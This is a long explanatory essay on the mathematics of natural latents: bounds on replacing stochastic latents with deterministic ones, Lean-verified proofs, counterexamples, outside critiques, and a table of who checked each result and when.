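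The bound is still too loose for the two batches of 1,000 die rolls. The exact bias has a total error of about 5 bits, so the theorem allows the deterministic latent an error of up to 35 bits, while a constant latent has an error of only 15 bits. Each time the batches double in length, the shared information grows by 2.5 bits and the errors of the bias stay the same, so the bound would improve on a constant latent only at about 250,000 rolls per batch. With C = 1771, the batches would have needed more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rolls.

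The new bound is 7 times the total error, or 21ε if ε is the largest error. This is looser than the 9ε bound Wentworth and Lorell believed they had in 2025. Reducing the constant from 7 to 3 would guarantee 9ε, and the known lower limit does not rule that out.

One intermediate result shows why the exact statement behind a headline figure also needs checking. A reader had the model Claude Opus 5 rebuild the proof of the constant 698 from a clean copy. All 8,734 build steps succeeded, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. But the theorem with 698 was about an internal quantity, and the two theorems meant for others to use still had the constant 1771. Both statements were true, but anyone citing the file for the smaller constant would have had to know which theorem to import.

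### More than two observables

Lorell's theorem covers two observables. Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version in Lean for any number of observables, again in terms of total KL errors. The constant in this version depends on the number of observables.

At first this proof did not cover the case its contributor intended. The contributor had checked the definitions and was satisfied with them. Then someone asked about the error measure, and the contributor noticed that the theorem was about weak redundancy (all the observables but one are enough) instead of strong redundancy (any single one is enough). The two conditions differ only in the extension to more than two observables.

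The kernel could not have caught this, because the theorem was correct as stated. The contributor has since proved bounds for both conditions and for every condition between them, where the latent must remain recoverable without a given number of observables.

Before this extension appeared, Claude Opus 5 had cautioned about attempting it. The proof of 698 relies on tools made for exactly two variables, such as maximal correlation, which is the highest possible correlation between a function of one variable and a function of the other. The general version did not follow from replacing 2 with n, so it needed its own proof.

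### A stronger version that is false

The theorem limits the total error, so a deterministic latent may do worse than the stochastic one on mediation and make up for it on redundancy. One contributor disliked this and wanted a cleaner result, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy errors are at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's.

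Another reader posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had found. In it, X1 is a fair bit, and X2 is a copy of X1 that is wrong 10% of the time. They share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. Λ equals X1 a random 10% of the time and is blank otherwise.

When Λ is blank, the two bits are as dependent as before, and when it reveals X1, they are independent. The mediation error is therefore 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits. Given X2, Λ adds information only when it is not blank, so the redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits. The other redundancy error is zero.

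A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is over the cap of 0.478, so the deterministic latent has to vary. To find the cheapest one that does, arrange the four possible pairs of values in a ring:

(0,0) – (0,1) – (1,1) – (1,0) – back to (0,0).

Neighbours in the ring agree on one observable and differ on the other. If a function gives two neighbours different values, knowing the observable they agree on still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the function's value, which is the entropy of a 90/10 split. Each observable value occurs half the time, so every such break in the ring adds half that amount to the total redundancy error.

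A function that varies must break the ring in at least two places, since a ring with one break is still connected. Its redundancy errors therefore total at least 0.469 bits. A copy of X1 breaks the ring exactly twice and achieves this minimum.

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals X1 one time in ten | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
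| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Among deterministic latents under the cap, the smallest redundancy error is ten times that of the stochastic latent. If Λ reveals X1 one time in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, so no constant can bound it in general. This example is consistent with the theorem about total error, because the copy of X1 has a smaller total error than Λ.

The failure occurs because a stochastic latent can switch at random between a copy and a constant, and so reach any compromise between their errors, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. A cap slightly below the constant's mediation error rules out the constant, and the next deterministic choice has a much larger error.

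This example no longer works if the cap is relaxed slightly. If the deterministic latent may have 1.1 times the stochastic mediation error, a constant becomes acceptable whenever Λ reveals X1 less than about 9% of the time, and the ratio cannot exceed 11. Nobody in the discussion had proved that the relaxed cap works for every distribution, but the contributor who had wanted the capped theorem was studying a weaker version of it.

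Claude Opus 5 also suggested giving mediation a different weight in the total. The existing theorem gives a bound for any fixed weight w, with C multiplied by w if w is at least 1 and by 1/w if w is less than 1. It is harder to determine whether one constant works for all weights at once.

### Using a proof that has no prose version

Lorell left the original proof out of the announcement, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". Lorell had not gone through the proof's internals carefully, and called this both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

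Researchers can use the theorem without understanding the proof. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent whose errors total s bits. With C = 7, there is a deterministic latent Δ with a total error of at most 7s. The deterministic version of the central theorem then implies that anyone with an exact mediator has at most 7s bits of uncertainty about Δ. Alice has at most 8s bits of uncertainty, because her own latent's mediation error is at most s. Neither bound requires assuming that the two agents' latents are independent given the data.

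Anyone using the theorem still has to find Δ. Lorell would like a constructive proof, which would give a method for finding the latent. For a small table, a computer can try every function. If functions that differ only in their output labels count as the same, there are 15 functions of two binary observables and 21,147 of two observables with three values each. For two observables with ten values each, there are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵, so an exhaustive search is infeasible, and the theorem alone gives no shortcut.

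The first proof also did not explain why the theorem is true. One reader asked Lorell whether the problem had been so hard because an intermediate theory that would make the proof short was missing, or because the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped that a simpler proof would give some insight.

If the true constant is close to 2, a proof that gives 500 probably loses most of the precision in steps that have little to do with the problem. A participant in the discussion expected a nearly tight proof to show much more about how stochastic and deterministic latents are related.

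Olson's proof of the constant below 7 comes with a blueprint, a document that sets out a Lean proof in ordinary mathematical writing. The reader who had given up on Fable had promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof once someone reached a small constant.

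## Who checked each result, and what had been built on it by then?

Apart from Lean's kernel, nearly all known checkers of natural latents results were LessWrong readers. Some re-proved a result, some searched for counterexamples by computer, and some only asked questions in a comment thread. In the table, an outside check is one done by someone other than the people who announced the result.

| Result | Announced | Outside check | Used before the check by | Used afterwards by |
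|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for combining diagrams | 16 Nov 2023 | Oli, comments, by May 2024: one rule false | The central theorem | Later diagram proofs, with the rule corrected |
| Central theorem, stochastic version | 27 Dec 2023 | A reader's reproof, after Nov 2023; an algebraic reproof, after Sept 2025 | The draft paper of March 2025 (before the second reproof) | Later work mostly uses the deterministic version |
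| Latent built by redrawing every observable | 6 June 2024 | None on record | The authors' switch to strong redundancy | – |
| Failure under approximate agreement | 7 June 2024 | Readers' comments, mostly about its importance | – | The case for the Solomonoff version |
| Central theorem, deterministic version | 19 July 2024 | The same algebraic reproof, after Sept 2025 | The paper of Sept 2025 | Guarantees that combine it with the Lean proof |
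| Solomonoff version | 2024 | A reviewer's comment: no rigorous examples, no proof of existence | – | Wentworth's replies about approximate agreement |
| Mixture theorem | 22 Aug 2024 | None on record, though its mediation half is false as stated | – | – |
| Resampling theorem | 21 Aug 2025 | Gillen and Harwood, counterexample, Oct 2025 | The next day's proof | – |
| First stochastic-to-deterministic proof | 22 Aug 2025 | Fell with the resampling theorem, Oct 2025 | The choice of definitions in the Sept 2025 paper | – |
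| Translation guarantee, deterministic version | 5 Sept 2025 | Readers' comments: two faults in a figure, none in the text | – | – |
| Chaining theorem | Oct 2025 | None on record | – | – |
| Resampling under the Jensen-Shannon divergence | 31 Oct 2025 | A reader's numerical search: no violations | – | Harwood and Gillen, as evidence for the conjecture |
| Ratio of 1.82 for two fair bits | Jan 2026 | Lorell's numerical tests, 2026: a similar constant; Olson's Lean proof, 2026: at most 2 | – | – |
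| Stochastic-to-deterministic theorem | 11 Aug 2026 | Lean's kernel; a commenter's independent statement, through Comparator | – | Proofs of smaller constants and of a version for more observables |

### The critiques of 2023

Wentworth's work had met outside criticism before natural latents. His earlier theorems were about natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favors them. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a review of this work in 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, later published his own review, but he thought theirs was more thorough and more precise about which parts of the mathematics were doubtful.

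Soares shared Wentworth's goal and had questioned Wentworth about the results for most of a 36-hour journey, but found the technical claims oversold. Soares objected mainly to a theorem about an infinite list of random variables. The theorem uses a process that repeatedly picks one variable at random and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. F is the most detailed function of the data that this process never changes. According to the theorem, once F is known, variables far enough along the list carry almost no information about any finite-entropy function of the data.

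Soares did not particularly doubt the result. But it requires infinitely many variables, and Soares could not get a version from Wentworth that worked well for a finite number. This matters because the theory is supposed to explain concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows in the world.

Noisy copies of a bit show how large the gap is. Let each variable be a copy of a fair bit B that is wrong 10% of the time. With infinitely many copies, redrawing them one at a time never changes the majority value, so F is B, and the copies are independent given B. With 1,000 copies, or even a million, redrawing eventually turns any string into any other, so F is a constant and accounts for none of the 0.53 bits of mutual information between the first copy and the last 500.

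The natural latents framework largely meets this objection. In the same example, B is a natural latent over two batches of 500 copies. Its mediation error is zero and its redundancy errors are below 10⁻¹¹⁰ bits. The central theorem applies to those batches as they are and gives explicit bounds. Wentworth and Lorell introduced the framework partly because they saw it as the first to handle approximation well.

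Soares also complained about a theorem that assumes a short summary containing everything a large set of data reveals about a latent, then derives the mathematical form the distribution must have. Soares called the existence of that summary the "magic step". The same can be said of the natural latents theorems, which describe what follows if a good latent exists but do not establish how often one does.

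Soares also recommended testing Wentworth's claims by pressing on an abstract statement until it became a specific minimal example, and regretted that hardly anyone did this. Both later refutations use such an example, three bits for the false diagram rule and a fire alarm for the resampling theorem.

### Readers who worked through the proofs

The reader who proved the central theorem again from memory had seen Wentworth go through it on a whiteboard at a conference a couple of weeks earlier. They did it as an exercise, using axioms of conditional independence that were new to them. Their bounds were weaker than the published ones, so their proof is better evidence for the theorem than for the published constants. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* is a better check on the constants because it derives the same inequalities algebraically.

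Other readers tested single steps. One was suspicious of the arrow that the diagram proof adds between the two latents, because it looked optional. This reader tried to finish the proof without the arrow, which would have given a much stronger theorem, but failed because the variables then had no single ordering that fitted all the diagrams the proof had to combine.

Another reader tried to refute a conjecture in the founding post. The conjecture was that if any natural latent exists, then redrawing every observable at the same time, each from its distribution given all the others, produces a list of values that is itself a natural latent. The reader's example was 100 random numbers up to a million, rerolled until their sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. The reply was that no natural latent seems to exist in this example, in which case the conjecture doesn't apply.

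Whether a copy of all 100 numbers is an approximate natural latent depends on how much error one allows. The copy is an exact mediator, and under weak redundancy, leaving out any one number loses only 1 bit out of about 1,974. The redrawn list also has redundancy errors of about 1 bit each, and its mediation error is about 3.7 bits, compared with 18.9 bits for a constant. So the example does not count against the conjecture even if one accepts the copy as an approximate natural latent.

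In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved the conjecture under strong redundancy, for three or more observables, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. They showed that if any latent satisfies the conditions to within some error, the redrawn list also satisfies them, with an error that is larger by a bounded amount. This is one of the more useful results in the table because it gives a way to construct a latent instead of assuming one, but no outside check of it is on record. Wentworth later described the weak redundancy case as open.

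### What the annual review tested

In LessWrong's annual review, members vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. They reviewed the 2023 posts at the end of 2024, and the site published the results in February 2025. In their comments on the founding post, reviewers mostly discussed whether the idea is useful and hardly addressed the proofs.

One reviewer thought it deserved to be remembered as a classic, because many problems come down to connecting two very different models of the world, and natural latents identify variables that both should contain. The same reviewer said the main gap was that nobody knew which properties of environments and agents lead to many natural latents. The reviewer hoped for a theorem that would start from a limited agent and a complicated but well-understood source of data, and predict which parts of the agent's model will match the source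 and stay unchanged as more data arrives. Soares's second complaint, made more than a year earlier, was similar.

Another reviewer used the idea in conversation to notice when people were offering low-level observations, such as their own chats with a language model, about a high-level question, such as how society will respond to AI. The reviewer admitted that they would probably have learned the same lesson from ordinary Bayes nets, and voted +4 instead of +9.

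Elsewhere in the comments, a former scientist found it blindingly obvious that natural latents exist, since scientists find them all the time, but was glad to have a proof of the sense in which they are unique. Others doubted that the definition captures everyday concepts. One pointed out that individual people are independent given the concept "human" only if the concept includes everything that subgroups such as children have in common, and thought such a concept was ugly and far from what anyone means by the word.

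In a reader's example with donuts, whether a natural latent exists depends on which form of redundancy is required. Three boxes share an unknown ratio of big to small donuts, and the first two also share an unknown ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Given a large sample from each box, the size ratio is a good redund, but it does not explain why the first two samples agree on flavor. Adding the flavor ratio fixes this. Under the weak redundancy of the founding post, the two ratios together are a natural latent, because any two boxes are enough to estimate both. Under strong redundancy, no latent over all three boxes is natural, because the third box contains no information about the flavor ratio of the first two. One reply suggested separating each donut into its size and flavor, but conceded that the obvious way of doing so might find some "abstraction" in any collection of objects.

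### The September 2025 paper and its draft

The only formal write-up of the theory exists in two versions with the same title. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the first, dated 17 March 2025, for the proceedings of ILIAD, an AI alignment conference. They replaced it with a version dated 5 September 2025 and, in the accompanying post, called the old one "mediocre". They thank funders in both versions but mention no referees.

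| | Draft, March 2025 | Paper, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of latent | Stochastic | Deterministic |
| Redundancy | Any one observable can be left out | Each observable alone nearly determines the latent |
| Assumption about how the two latents are related | Independent given the data | None |
| What Bob's latent provides | The right probabilities for Alice's | The value of Alice's, nearly |
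| Latent that the guarantee covers | In general, a resampled copy of Alice's | Alice's own |
| Observables the agents must agree on | All n | Two |
| Main tool in the proof | The stitching rule | The Dangly Bit Lemma |

Both versions explain redundancy with a picture of a bike. In Wentworth and Lorell's draft, the bike's color is a redund because one can still tell what it is when a few pixels are hidden. In the September paper, the color is a redund because any one small patch shows it.

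The draft also has a section on whose probabilities the theorem is about. The paper drops that section because the deterministic theorem holds no matter how the two latents are related.

None of the paper's theorems depends on the failed proof of August 2025. The first theorem, that a mediator nearly determines every redund, follows from the Dangly Bit Lemma and the step that drops variables from a diagram. The appendices prove what both steps need. The second theorem is the translation guarantee. One direction of its proof applies the first theorem, and the other sets Bob's latent to X1 and then to X2. None of the five entries in the reference list is about natural latents.

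The decision to write the paper this way did depend on the August proof. Wentworth and Lorell believed that a deterministic natural latent could replace every stochastic one, so they thought they could use the simpler definition "without sacrificing generality". After the refutation, they struck out that explanation and added that the problem was still open. The post still listed it as open in November 2026, three months after Lorell's proof had settled it for two observables.

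The loss of generality shows in one of the paper's own examples. Wentworth and Lorell still present the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over 1,000 rolls because any 999 of them give about the same estimate, which is the draft's definition of redundancy. Under the paper's definition, a single roll would have to nearly determine the bias, but one roll gives very little information about it. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, as the paper then suggests, is not enough either. Even for a coin, if all biases are initially equally likely, 500 flips leave about 2.8 bits of uncertainty about the bias rounded to two decimal places, and each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits.

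The same example includes a warning that the error bound grows with the number of observables. That was true of the draft's theorem, but the new theorem can be applied to any two of the observables, so its bound does not have to grow with their number.

A reader got close to this point in the comments by asking whether the latent needs to be redundant over all the observables or only some. Wentworth and Lorell answered that two are enough but one is not. If one were enough, the redund could be X1 itself and the mediator could be X2, which may contain almost no information about X1.

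Readers also found two faults in the figure that states the translation guarantee, though the text states the theorem correctly. The figure omits the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator, and without that assumption a constant would qualify as her latent. It also shows a single latent for Bob, while the proof needs Alice's latent to follow from every latent Bob could use, including X1 and X2. The first reader to complain was told that they had probably misread the figure. A second reader then explained both omissions and drew a corrected version.

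### Who else has used the results

Few people besides Wentworth and Lorell had built on the theorems by late 2025, judging by links on the forum. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* has a list of twelve posts and comments that link to it, the latest from September 2025. Six are Wentworth and Lorell's own posts, and the rest are the results of the annual review, a post about note-taking software and four comments. The list would miss anyone who used a theorem without linking to the post.

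The most substantial outside project in those comments depends only on the diagram rules. A reader had spent a summer in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, trying to restate the rules in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose. The reader had found that one of them, the rule that several variables are jointly independent if each is independent of the rest, follows quickly from the setup and does not have to be assumed. The reader also suspected that a rule was missing from Wentworth and Lorell's set, but had not found it. The false reordering rule could have affected this work, but an error in the natural latents theorems would not.

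A reader's proposal under the September paper relies on the deterministic theorem. Suppose a person and an AI system start with the same predictions about some future observations. The AI's latent is a mediator, and the quantity the person cares about is a redund. The AI then makes the observations and updates its latent, and the person works out the quantity from the latent without seeing the observations. The theorem supports this as long as the two keep agreeing about the observables, but Wentworth expected such updates to run into the theorem's weakness when agreement is only approximate. The reader also saw a difficulty in that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

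Someone else asked whether anybody had turned the proof into an algorithm for translating between two models. For exact latents, a simple algorithm takes any value of X1 that is possible given Bob's latent and computes Alice's latent from it. Every such value gives the same answer. The hard part is finding a natural latent in a large model.

When asked about uses in AI safety, Wentworth said that anyone applying the results directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused", and that the plan was to work out the core of a theory of agency first.

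### The bounty on maximal redunds

On 6 May 2025, two weeks after the bounty for the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty, of $500 + $500, on whether an approximately deterministic maximal redund always exists. Such a redund nearly determines all the others. A natural latent is always a maximal redund. In the exact case, so is the block label, even when no natural latent exists.

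A maximal redund does not always exist if its errors must stay within a fixed multiple of the other redunds' errors. Let X1 be a string of a million independent fair bits, and let X2 be a copy in which each bit is flipped with probability 0.001. Each bit of X1 is a redund with an error of 0.0114 bits, so a maximal redund would have to nearly determine all of them. The whole string does, but its redundancy error is about 11,400 bits. Leaving out part of the string reduces this error, but the latent then fails to determine the omitted bits. Coarser summaries do not help either, because any function that nearly determines each of the million bits will almost certainly change when a thousand of them flip, so X2 does not determine its value. Longer strings make the ratio of errors arbitrarily large.

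A commenter on the September 2025 paper had reached a similar conclusion and cited their own counterexample, in which keeping one of the errors small makes another grow without limit. Neither example rules out a version of the claim that allows the errors to grow with the size of the observables. No theorem in the table assumes that a maximal redund always exists, and the maximality theorem is unaffected because it assumes a natural latent.

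### Was it a mistake to announce results so early?

Posting unchecked proofs on a forum led to the discovery of errors. Oli's exchange with Wentworth exposed the false diagram rule within about six months, and Gillen and Harwood refuted the resampling theorem within eight weeks. Soares's review of the earlier theorems, which came out of private conversations, remained unpublished for about a year.

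Wentworth and Lorell probably would not have found the second error by waiting. Both teams at first took the numerical violations for rounding error, but Gillen and Harwood had a reason to keep looking because they wanted a better constant. Oli had wanted to remove an assumption. Both errors were found because someone was trying to improve the result, and reading the proof with interest was much less effective. In a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader who had tried several ways of removing the Pareto stage, which has a gap of its own, called the proof "fantastic".

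This kind of checking doesn't cover results that nobody wants to extend. The mixture theorem of August 2024 fails for a pair of fair bits, and there is no record of any reader noticing.

The early announcement led to other decisions before anyone had tested the proof. Wentworth and Lorell closed the $500 bounty at once, which removed the reward for working on a problem that was still open. Two weeks later they finished a paper whose definitions they had chosen because of the proof. The damage was small because the paper proves its theorems without relying on that proof, so correcting the accompanying post was enough. If they had used the August theorem to extend the guarantee to stochastic latents, the paper would have needed a retraction six weeks after its date.

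The early posts were probably worth publishing, but closing the bounty and settling the paper's definitions so soon was a mistake. Waiting two months for an outside attempt to improve the bound would have done little harm. Lorell checked the 2026 proof in Lean before announcing it, so readers only had to check the statement, which was a much shorter job.
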